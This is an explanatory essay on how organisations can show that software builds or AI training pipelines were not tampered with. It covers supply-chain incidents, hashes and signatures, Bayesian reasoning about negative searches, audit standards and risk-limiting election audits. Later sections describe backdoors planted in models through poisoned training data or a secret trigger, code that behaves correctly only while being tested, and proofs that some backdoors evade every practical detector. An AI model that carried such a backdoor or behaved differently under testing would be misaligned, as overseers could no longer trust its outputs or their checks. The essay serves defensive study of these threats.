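# Evidence that a software system or AI training pipeline was not tampered with

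## What a claim of no tampering asserts

The US standards agency NIST defines tampering as an intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its data or its intended behaviour. The change could be to code, data, settings or an AI model's weights, and it could be made by an outsider, an employee or an automated agent. Companies that sell software or train AI models sometimes have to state publicly that no tampering occurred, usually after an intruder has been inside their network. Their customers can seldom inspect the product themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the statement.

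### Changed, or only copied

NIST's *information security* entry defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see it. Someone can breach confidentiality by copying a company's source code without changing any file, or breach integrity by secretly adding one line to that code without taking anything.

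An intruder at F5, a maker of network equipment, reached the source code of its BIG-IP product line. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*, the company acknowledged this and said it had "no evidence of modification to our software supply chain", including its source code and its build and release pipelines. Computer Weekly quoted a security executive who feared that attackers could still use the stolen data as a master key.

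SAP, the German maker of business software, said in November 2026 that it had found "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer business data". That claim is about confidentiality, but the worry in the press was about integrity. Antoniuk (2026) recounts in *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* that Der Spiegel had reported that attackers obtained employees' login tokens, which allowed them to copy and modify source code SAP kept on GitHub, a code hosting service. SAP's statement could be true even if altered code had reached customers, and Antoniuk says it is unclear whether any did. SAP had not publicly confirmed the token theft or the code changes by 4 December, according to Rojas (2026) in *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*.

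Even within a single system, an account may have permission to read a file but not to modify it. When Microsoft (2020) discovered that intruders had used one of its internal accounts to view source code, it concluded that the code was unchanged because the account had no permission to modify code or engineering systems, and the investigation confirmed that no changes had been made. The lack of permission is good evidence, but only if the permission system itself was not disabled or bypassed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software development, comes with a catalogue of attacks called *Threats & mitigations*. One of its examples is an administrator who turns off a protection rule, pushes a change and turns the rule back on.

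### Where a change can enter

A build pipeline is the set of machines and steps that turn source code into an artifact, a finished file that people use. Programmers write the source code as readable text and keep it in a repository, which records each revision. A build machine fetches one revision, adds the dependencies (packages that other people wrote) and translates it all into a program. The publisher then puts the program on a server for users to download.

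A training pipeline produces an AI model, and the artifact at the end of it is a file of weights: the numbers, often many billions of them, by which the model turns an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights. In each training step the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce the error. In its simplest form the rule is

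w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch, g for the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a change at step 1,000 feeds into everything afterwards. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point, so that a crash does not cost the developer the whole run.

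In an October 2023 post on its security blog, Google described AI training as a kind of software build and training data as a kind of dependency, and said attackers can attack both pipelines in the same ways.

| Point of entry | Build pipeline | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An extra line in the program's source code | An extra line in the training code, or a changed setting |
| Dependencies | A doctored library or build tool | The same, or a doctored older model from which the new one starts |
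| Data | Seldom plays a part | Added, removed or relabelled examples |
| Machine | Malware that swaps files during the build | Malware that alters batches or weights during a step |
| Intermediate files | A doctored cache of parts that later builds reuse | An edited checkpoint from which training resumes |
| Release | A substitute program on the download server | A substitute weight file on the download server |

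Most of the attacks in the build column have already happened. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives one example for each stage. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious revisions. Codecov's attackers left the source code unchanged and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded the product. SolarWinds made network-management software that many governments and large companies ran. Its attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

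Dependencies include the tools that a pipeline runs on itself. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy, a popular security scanner, inside build pipelines. The code stole keys and passwords from every pipeline that ran a scan, including that of LiteLLM, a language model gateway downloaded 95 million times a month. Five days later, the group used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

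SLSA therefore distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code reflects the producer's intent, went through the expected process and wasn't modified after acceptance. Build integrity means that the artifact was built from those unmodified sources and dependencies by the intended recipe. A company could examine every line in its repository and still miss malicious code inserted during the build, as happened at SolarWinds.

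### Hashes, signatures and logs

Nearly all checks for tampering rely on a few kinds of record. One is the hash, or digest, a short string computed from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check that they have identical files by comparing SHA-256 hashes.

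A publisher computes a digital signature from a hash using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's holder signed exactly these bytes. Hashes and signatures do not prevent changes, which fits a definition in NIST's *integrity* entry under which data has integrity if nobody has modified it in an "unauthorized and undetected manner". A valid signature also does not show what the bytes do. Xataka's *Ciberataque a SAP, la mayor empresa de software de Europa* (2026), citing the US cyber-defence agency, reports that the malicious SolarWinds file bore the company's legitimate signature. The attackers had added the file during development, and the company signed it along with the rest.

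A log is a file that records events as they happen, such as who logged in, which program wrote to which file, and what the error was at each training step. An intruder with sufficient rights can edit it. A repository's revision history has the same weakness. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker adds a malicious revision, waits for the publisher to build a release from it, and then overwrites the history to remove the revision.

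### Three forms of the claim

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each in a 140-gigabyte file. Training ends in February, the developer puts the file on a download server on 1 March, and on 20 March it discovers that an intruder has been in its network. What can the developer say about the file?

A claim of no tampering can mean **"we searched and found nothing"**. For example, investigators might read a server's logs for 1 to 20 March and see no sign that anyone wrote to a file. They could still have missed a write that the server did not log, an entry that the intruder deleted, or anything that happened before 1 March. The strength of the evidence depends on the search's detection power, the probability that it would have found tampering of a stated kind if there had been any. Statisticians express that strength as a likelihood ratio.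 Trellix, a security company, made such a claim in 2026 after someone gained access to part of its source code. TechRadar's *Trellix confirms data breach* reports that the company's investigation "to date" had found no evidence of an effect on its release or distribution process, or that anyone had "exploited" the code. That wording does not settle whether anyone had edited the code in the repository.

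The claim can be that the file **matches a reference copy**, which is a version believed to be good, or just its hash. The developer hashes the file on the server on 20 March and gets the same 64-character hash that it recorded in February and kept offline. Within its scope, this claim is far stronger, since not one bit of the file differs. But if the intruder altered the training data in January, the reference copy already contains the result. If the developer had kept the reference hash on the same server as the file, the intruder could have replaced both. A match on 20 March also doesn't rule out that the intruder replaced the file on 5 March and restored it on 7 March, after thousands of downloads. And a match covers only the copy that someone hashed. SLSA describes an employee of a hosting service who delivers malicious source code to one customer and the regular version to everyone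 else.

The claim can also be **"we repeated the process and got the same result"**. A second team uses the recorded data, code and settings to train the model again on other machines, then compares the final weights. A match would be strong evidence against interference by the original machines, including an edit to a checkpoint halfway through, which a comparison with the February hash could never reveal. It would not expose doctored inputs. If somebody planted a few hundred documents in the training data before the first run, the second run uses the same documents and produces the same weights. Even without tampering, two runs may end with slightly different weights, because processors that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently. The team therefore needs a rule for how much difference to accept. A full repetition also costs about as much as the original training.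 A cheaper check repeats only part of the run, starting from a saved checkpoint, but the soundness of that checkpoint is then a trust assumption, meaning that the check relies on it without testing it.

Organisations may well combine these claims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after a break-in in July 2026, uses one sentence to report "no evidence of tampering" for the AI models the company hosts and "verified clean" for its own software packages.

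### What makes a claim testable

An outsider can test a claim of no tampering only if it specifies what object and period it covers, what kind of tampering it rules out, how that was checked and who checked it.

A claim of no tampering needs to cover something narrower than "our systems". F5 did fairly well by naming its source code, build pipeline and release pipeline. The boundary is easy to get wrong with AI models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that the public sites that distribute models mix weights with code that runs when a user loads the model, so an untouched weight file can arrive with an altered loader.

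Microsoft (2021) offers a usable model for stating the period that a claim covers. In its closing report on the SolarWinds campaign, Microsoft dated the first viewing of a source file to late November 2020 and the last to when it secured the affected accounts. It also named the products (small parts of Azure, Intune and Exchange) whose code the intruders had in some cases downloaded. Someone who later found signs of an intrusion in October would know that the account was incomplete.

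The kind of tampering matters because each method detects some kinds better than others. A hash comparison catches any change to a file after the reference date, even a trivial one, whereas a test of a model's answers might catch a crude change and miss a subtle one. A claim that nobody replaced a file needs different evidence from a claim that nobody influenced the model.

To judge the method, the reader needs to know which logs the investigators read and how far back those logs went, or where the reference hash came from. Much of this depends on what the developer recorded beforehand. Tan and colleagues propose that a training record should list the versions of the datasets, the training code and its settings, the random seeds, the software libraries and the type of processor, together with a checksum of the training log and the hash of the resulting model file. Tying the record to that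 hash prevents anyone from passing it off as the record of a different model. Their position paper has no experimental results so far, but the list is a fair guide to what a second team would need to repeat a run.

Finally, it matters who checked. F5 had two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, review its assessment. This is better than relying on a company's own word, but outside reviewers still depend on the records and access the client gives them.

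A modest but testable claim about the model above might be that, between 1 and 20 March, the download server sent out no weight file other than the one the developer hashed in February, and that an outside firm established this by comparing the February hash, from an offline record, with the hash of every file the server sent. The claim does not cover the training run.

### Harm that somebody authorised

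A file can pass all of these checks and still be dangerous, because integrity is measured against what somebody authorised. The clearest case is a dishonest producer, and SLSA gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious without any intruder altering it. According to SLSA, its controls cannot directly mitigate this threat, and users need some other basis for trusting the producer.

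Even in an honest organisation, it can be hard to decide whether a change was authorised. Many organisations require a second person to approve each change to the source code, but two employees can collude, a reviewer can approve without reading, or an author can disguise a malicious change as an innocent mistake (SLSA calls this a "bugdoor"). SLSA does not currently address any of the three. It also describes a company that exempts documentation from review, which lets an attacker submit a malicious program by naming it help.md, since the .md ending marks documentation files. The change follows every written rule but defeats the rules' purpose. Whether it was authorised depends on whether authority comes from the procedure or from what the organisation meant to allow. SLSA's definition of source integrity includes both, but a signature or a log can at most show that people followed the procedure.

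A model can acquire a backdoor from its training data even when the pipeline runs as intended and every hash matches. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. For example, a developer may authorise the collection of text from the open web, where a stranger may have placed pages in the hope that they would be used for training. Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out such a backdoor. Google believes that inspecting the finished model cannot rule it out either, and compares such inspection to taking apart a compiled program to look for malware.

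## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing happened

An investigation that finds no sign of tampering can still be evidence that none happened. When companies report such a result after a break-in, a common reply is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Rapid7's *The Absence of Evidence in Breaches*, a post on the security company's blog, applies this slogan to public statements that contain the words "no evidence". The complaint is fair, since a company can write those words after searching a large set of records or because it keeps no records worth searching. But taken literally, the slogan would make every investigation worthless unless it found something.

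Cook (2011) suggests that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" would be correct as "absence of evidence is not proof of absence". Three centuries without a sighting are overwhelming evidence that the dodo is extinct, but they aren't proof. Scientists also thought the coelacanth, a fish known only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this.

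### What a clean search does to the odds

Let T stand for "there was tampering" and N for "the search found nothing". Bayes' rule gives the probability of tampering after a clean search:

P(T | N) = P(N | T) · P(T) / [P(N | T) · P(T) + P(N | not T) · P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability a reasonable person would assign to tampering before the search. P(N | T) is the probability that the search misses tampering when it exists, which is one minus the search's detection power. P(N | not T) is the probability that the search finds nothing in a clean system, which is less than one because searches raise false alarms, for example over an odd but innocent login.

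Suppose that 500 of 10,000 companies in the same position have had their systems tampered with, a prior of 5%. Each company runs a search that has a detection power of 90% and finds nothing in 95% of clean systems. The search misses 50 of the tampered systems and finds nothing in 9,025 of the clean ones, so 50 of the 9,075 companies that report finding nothing are wrong, or about 0.55%. If the detection power were only 20%, the search would miss 400 tampered systems, and 400 of the 9,425 companies that reported finding nothing would be wrong, or about 4.2%. Companies could make the same public statement in both cases, but the weaker search barely lowers the probability of tampering from the original 5%.

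The same calculation is shorter using odds. The odds of tampering after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(N | T) / P(N | not T), so a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, for the good search and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for the poor one.

| Detection power | Likelihood ratio of "nothing found" | Probability of tampering afterwards, prior 5% | The same, prior 50% |
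|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.55% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 4.2% | 46% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 50% |

The table includes the last column because the 5% prior is only an illustration. A company that has just found an intruder with permission to write to its build machines should start with a much higher prior, and then even a search with 90% power that finds nothing leaves nearly a one in ten chance of tampering. Investigators can't choose one prior for every customer, but they can report the likelihood ratio, or the facts needed to estimate it, and each customer can apply it to their own prior.

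The search in the bottom row reports tampering in 5% of tampered systems and 5% of clean ones. Because the rates are the same, neither a report of tampering nor the lack of one is evidence about whether a system was tampered with, so this is the case where the slogan is right.

It is wrong in every other row, for a reason that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The prior probability of tampering is a weighted average of the probability after a find and the probability after finding nothing. If a find would raise the probability above the prior, finding nothing has to lower it, because an average can't lie below both of its parts. Anyone who would treat a suspicious log entry as evidence of tampering must therefore treat a search that finds no such entries as some evidence against it.

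The two effects can differ greatly in size, as the philosopher Elliott Sober emphasized in a 2009 article on the slogan. He measured evidence by the likelihood ratio, and his main example was fossils. Biologists take a fossil with features halfway between those of two living species as evidence that the species share an ancestor. Not finding such a fossil is evidence against a shared ancestor, but usually only weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up few of those that exist. Similarly, in the poor search above, a find would have multiplied the odds of tampering by four (0.20/0.05), whereas finding nothing only multiplies them by 0.84.

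Sober also discussed an old example about fishing. A net with a wide mesh catches only large fish, whatever lives in the lake, so a catch without small fish is no evidence either way about whether the lake has any. Similarly, an investigator who reads only the login records of a download server would miss an intruder who changed a file through a program that was already running.

A second search that finds nothing lowers the odds of tampering further, but only if it could fail for different reasons from the first. If two independent searches each have 90% power, finding nothing in both multiplies the odds of tampering by about 0.01. If both teams read the same logs and the intruder deleted the relevant lines, the second search adds almost no evidence.

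### Inferred, but never proved

An incident responder at Lockheed Martin, writing for the security training organisation SANS, described a client that had discovered a serious weakness in a website and wanted to know whether anyone had exploited it. The weakness let visitors bypass the login and see other people's personal data. He called this kind of investigation "uncident response". Investigators usually start with a known compromise and work back to the weakness that let the attacker in.

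He argues that the two possible answers need different kinds of reasoning. If the analyst finds traces of an attack, they can deduce that somebody exploited the weakness. If they find none and conclude that nobody did, they are generalising from limited facts, and only someone who knew everything that had happened on the system could be certain. Even after finding several compromises, an analyst can't be sure that there were no more. Confidence depends on the data, and he puts the extreme case as "No logs = no conclusions".

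The post's author repeats the slogan to summarize this argument, but the argument supports only Cook's version. He plainly thought that finding nothing had some value, since he told the client "with high confidence" that no widespread exploitation had occurred. Both the argument and his confidence are consistent with Bayes' rule, because the probability of tampering in the table can become very small but reaches zero only if detection power is 100%.

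The word "widespread" also made his conclusion much easier to support. Suppose that each use of the weakness had a 20% chance of leaving a trace he would notice, independently of the others. He would miss a single use 80% of the time, but the chance of missing all of 30 uses is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. The same thin logs can therefore be good evidence that nobody used the weakness on a large scale, yet nearly useless for showing that nobody used it at all. This makes it hard to rule out tampering with such logs, because an attacker may need to make only one change to one file.

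He advised explaining these limits to the client beforehand, separating observations from interpretations, and refusing to draw a conclusion when the data can't support one. He thought "I do not know" was sometimes the only correct answer, even though clients press for a conclusion.

### Measuring detection power

So far we have assumed a value for the detection power. Investigators can measure it by planting harmless changes of a known kind and seeing whether the search finds them. *The value of the True Positive* (2022), a post first published on the security blog Vectra's Unfiltered, describes how responders do this on a small scale. Before reporting that nobody stole data along a certain path, they should send harmless data down that path and confirm that their tools detect it. To learn which logs record a login attempt, they can try to log in to the public website under the name "findmeifyoucan"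 and search every tool for that name an hour later, since logs can take a while to arrive.

The post recommends another check for past events. Before saying that a particular internet address never contacted the network in March, an investigator should confirm that the March logs show *other* addresses contacting it. A planted test only shows whether the logging works today. If somebody had switched the logging off for a week in March, today's test would still succeed, but a search of the logs would miss any contact during that week. Investigators of real break-ins often discover that the logs they need are missing.

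Finding one planted change shows only that a search can work, so estimating how often it works requires planting many. The developer from earlier, which wants to know whether the intruder replaced the weight file on its download server, could set up a copy of that server and have one team replace weight files on 20 occasions using different accounts and methods. A second team would then look for the replacements in the logs without knowing when they happened. If the second team finds 18, the estimated power is 90%, but with only 20 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the power is 68%, a clean search would reduce a prior of 5% to about 1.7%, roughly three times the result at 90% power. The second team should also search some copies in which nobody changed anything, because the calculation also depends on the rate of false alarms.

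A bigger worry is that the planted changes may be easier to find than a real intruder's. Suppose half of all plausible tampering is crude, and the search finds 95% of it, while the other half is subtle, and the search finds 5%. The overall power is 50%, but if there was tampering and the search missed it, the chance that it was subtle is 95%. A clean result therefore makes crude tampering much less likely but leaves subtle tampering about as likely as before. Testers should describe what they planted when they report detection power, and so should researchers who measure detection rates by planting backdoors in trained models.

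### How auditors word a negative conclusion

Financial auditors have long had to report that they looked for errors and found none, and their profession has rules for wording such reports. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is an international standard for engagements that concern something other than past financial statements, so it could in principle cover a company's statement about its build pipeline. It distinguishes two levels of assurance. What it calls "engagement risk" is the risk of a miss, meaning that the auditor gives a wrong conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. A misstatement can be intentional or not, and it is material, roughly, if it could change what users of the information decide.

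| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Planning | Identify areas where a material misstatement is likely, and design checks for them | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement, and design checks that respond to them |
| Internal controls | Consider the process that produced the information | Evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they are in place; test whether they work if the conclusion relies on them |
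| When something looks wrong | Do more work until it is clear whether there is a material misstatement | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing has come to the auditor's attention that suggests a material misstatement | In the auditor's opinion, the information is right in all material respects |

An auditor giving limited assurance about the weight file might write that, based on the work described, nothing came to their attention to suggest that anyone replaced it between 1 and 20 March. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would write that, in their opinion, the developer's statement that nobody replaced the file is correct in all material respects. Reasonable assurance would require more than interviews with the administrators. The auditor would have to examine who could write to the server and, if the conclusion relied on those permissions,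 test whether they had actually blocked unauthorized writes.

Statements such as F5's "no evidence of modification" are worded like an auditor's limited-assurance conclusion. The wording is less of a problem than the usual omission of the context an auditor would have to provide. Under the IAASB standard, the report must summarise the work, and a limited-assurance report must also say that its assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been. If the auditor can't obtain enough evidence, they must qualify the conclusion, give no conclusion, or withdraw where the law allows it. An auditor who finds that a server kept no logs therefore can't simply report that nothing came to their attention.

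Neither level comes with a percentage. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), on a newer standard that uses the same two levels, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. A reader can't apply Bayes' rule to either level without knowing what procedures the auditor used and how often those procedures work.

### No failures in n trials

Sometimes the evidence is a run of trials without a failure, and then statistics does supply a percentage. Suppose that failures occur at a rate p and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a clean run, at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

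(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run would find nothing less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above about 1%. Eypasch and colleagues advised using the rule for n above 30. At 30, it gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%.

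The bound uses only the trial results, whereas Bayes' rule would also use what people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when no event has occurred, and that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 300 clean trials, for example, the upper 95% limit is about 1% under a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, and about 0.64% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious limit may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

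The rule would suit some claims about the weight file quite well. If an outside firm picked 300 of the March downloads at random, hashed them and found that all of them matched the February hash, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the downloads were bad, but not that none were. The sample would almost certainly miss an attack like SLSA's example, in which a hosting employee serves malicious code to a single customer.

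The rule can fail much more badly against an adversary, because its trials have to resemble the cases that matter and an adversary can choose a case the trials don't cover. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes a fuel pump that passed every official inspection. The inspector always filled a 10-gallon can, and the pump delivered exactly 10 gallons. After that it slowed the flow while the display kept counting at the normal rate, so a customer who paid for 20 gallons might get 18. Three hundred inspections would have shown only that the pump rarely delivers too little on 10-gallon sales.

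A backdoor in a language model works in much the same way. Suppose a tester sends the model 10,000 ordinary questions and every answer is fine. The rule of three then puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of bad answers to ordinary questions. If the trigger is a string of eight random words, the real rate may be far lower, since nobody types such a string by accident. The bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the string and can get the bad behaviour every time.

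Random sampling works against an adversary if the adversary has to change a sizeable share of the items to gain anything, and if the checker picks the sample unpredictably after the changes are in place. If the adversary has altered a fraction f of the items, n random picks miss every altered item with probability (1 − f)^n, no matter which ones the adversary chose. The same formula determines how many training steps a checker would need to repeat. Its best-developed use is in elections, where the number of votes needed to change the winner sets a minimum for f.

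### Checking the result instead of the machine

Nobody can realistically show that a voting machine's software is free of tampering. Appel and Stark (2020) note that modern machines contain operating systems such as Windows 7, which has fifty million lines of code. They expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines, or 5,000 to 50,000 in total, and an attacker can use some small portion of these to install fraudulent software.

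Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a requirement that avoids the problem. They call a voting system software-independent if a flaw or alteration in its software, even one that nobody notices, can't make the result wrong without leaving some way to discover that it is wrong. Rivest (2008), in a paper with the same title, offers a thought experiment as a test. If you could secretly replace any software in the system with your own, could you rig the election without fear of detection?

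Someone who tampered with the software in a touchscreen voting machine that keeps only electronic records could change the outcome without being detected. If voters mark paper ballots by hand and a scanner counts them, tampering could make the scanner report any result, but people could still count the ballots. Rivest's motto was "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He calls a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without a new election, and paper ballots can meet that condition too.

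Rivest considered the more obvious remedies and found them inadequate. Officials can cast test votes on a machine during an election to see if it counts them properly, but malicious code may receive a signal indicating whether it is being tested and, like the fuel pump, behave correctly only during tests. Officials could also check that a machine runs the certified version of its software, but this would not show that the certified version is free of errors.

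A paper record makes checking possible, but someone still has to check. According to a summary by Election Academy (2012), *Evidence-Based Elections*, by Philip Stark and David Wagner, argued that an election should find the real winners and produce convincing evidence that it did so, "or report that it cannot". Stark and Wagner defined evidence as "auditability + auditing". First, a compliance audit checks that the paper trail is complete and accurate enough to show who won. Then a risk-limiting audit compares the trail with the reported result. They argued that this approach gives more direct evidence of a correct outcome than certifying the machines in advance, and that it could work even with uncertified machines.

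In the second step, which Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain in detail, the auditors draw ballots at random and compare a human reading of each one with the machine's reading. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand, in which case the hand count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause, including fraud. A risk limit of 10% is therefore a detection power of at least 90%. People sometimes mistake the risk limit for the probability that the final result is wrong, which also depends on a prior and would normally be much smaller.

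In their example, 10,000 people cast ballots, and the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The margin is 500 votes, or 5% of the ballots. At a risk limit of 10%, if the human and machine readings agree on every ballot drawn, the audit can stop after

n = 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots.

A rough calculation shows why 96 ballots are enough. The most damaging error is to read a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner, which shifts the margin by two votes. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total, to report a lead of 500. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is 0.975 to the power of 96, or about 9%, which is below the limit of 10%. An attacker who alters fewer ballots is harder to catch but doesn't change who won.

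If the auditors find errors, they have to draw more ballots. If the machine gave the winner one vote too many on a single ballot in the sample, the required number rises from 96 to 124. If it switched one ballot from the runner-up to the winner, the number rises to 236. A closer race also requires a larger sample. With a margin of 1% and no errors, the formula gives 480 ballots.

The formula doesn't include the number of ballots cast, so the same 96 would be enough for ten million ballots with the same percentage margin. Lindeman and Stark also describe a simpler audit that ignores the machine's reading of individual ballots and looks only at the winner's share in the sample. They expected such an audit to need about 97 ballots for California's 2008 presidential vote, in which 13.7 million people cast ballots and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1%.

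After the audit, officials can say that the reported winner really won, or at least that the audit had a 90% chance of exposing the error if not. This holds even if every machine ran malicious code. Officials still can't say that nobody altered the machines, but for most purposes it is more useful to know who won. A software publisher or an AI developer could make a similar claim about any output that somebody can check without trusting the program that produced it. But a general-purpose language model has no equivalent of paper ballots to show what its answers should have been, and even a few bad answers could change the outcome.

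Such an audit depends entirely on the paper. Lindeman and Stark say that without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Rivest and Stark disagree about which paper deserves trust. Rivest accepted ballot-marking machines, which print a ballot after the voter makes choices on a screen, because he assumed that enough voters would read the printout to expose a machine that printed the wrong votes. Stark (2024) calls the ballot-marking machines that most Georgia voters used in the 2020 presidential election demonstrably untrustworthy, and argues that even a perfect hand count would not necessarily have revealed who won. He is criticizing the evidence for the reported result, which may still have been right. He adds that a proper audit of some contests does not show that the outcomes of the others were correct.

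## Mathematical limits on checking a finished program or model

Investigators can measure and improve a search's power to detect tampering, but computer scientists have proved several results that limit how far even a thorough inspection of a finished program or model can settle whether anyone tampered with it. How much each result matters in practice depends on its assumptions.

### No perfect virus detector

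In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects others by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes in altered form, into their code. He proved that no program can correctly decide, in every case, whether the program being checked is a virus.

The proof assumes that a perfect virus detector, D, exists. A virus writer could then write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and runs it on C. If D classifies C as a virus, C stops without infecting anything, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector exists. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what programs do when they run, including whether they have a backdoor.

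The theorem rules out only a detector that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. An analyst may well be able to judge one particular program, for example by showing that it has no instruction that writes to a file. A tool may also answer "don't know" for a program like C, and a cautious company could refuse to run any program that gets this answer.

Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some detection scheme will catch it. His example virus marked infected files by starting them with 1234567, so a tool that refuses to run such files stops it. But the virus writer can respond by changing the mark to 123456. Since perfect detection is impossible, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly says that this impossibility does not make detection hopeless.

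Cohen's theorem is also about how a program behaves, not whether someone altered it. It places no limit on comparing hashes, because the comparison doesn't require working out what the file does.

### A change that no source code contains

A compiler translates source code into a binary, the form of a program that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a compiler can carry a malicious change that is absent from all source code, including the compiler's own.

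He first explained how a compiler can contain a fact that is missing from its source code. The C compiler is written in C. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept \v for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise \v, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the new compiler's source and compiles it. The resulting binary translates \v as 11. The programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with \v, and every later compiler will get the number from the binary that compiled it.

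Thompson then used the same method for an attack. His altered compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source and insert both changes into each new version of itself. After compiling it once, he could delete the changes from the source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

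Reading a program's source shows what the binary does only if the compiler is trustworthy. Reading the compiler's source doesn't help, because an earlier compiler translated it. Thompson said that he could equally have tampered with an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concluded that important systems need independent limits on what they can do.

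Someone could still find the change by reading the machine instructions in the binary, although the tools for reading them are programs that could also have been altered. The attack works only while the altered compiler recognises the programs it targets. Cohen suggested rewriting the login program and the compiler so thoroughly that the altered compiler would fail to recognise them. A later method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check a compiler's binary.

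Training pipelines run on compiled libraries, so reading the training code has the same limit. A model's weights are even harder to check by reading, because no programmer wrote them and there is no readable description of what each one is for.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

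Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The dishonest one produces a classifier h′ and a key, and the holder of the key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

P(alarm | backdoored model) − P(alarm | honest model) ≈ 0

An efficient detector is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which measures the size of the problem. The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two probabilities, the detection power and the false alarm rate, shrinks faster than any fixed positive power of 1/n as n grows. Because the two probabilities are almost equal, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence.

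Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two such results, which differ in what the detector may examine.

| | Black-box undetectability | White-box undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector may use | The model's answers to inputs of its choice | The complete model, including all weights, and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights: cosine networks (known as random Fourier features) and ReLU networks |
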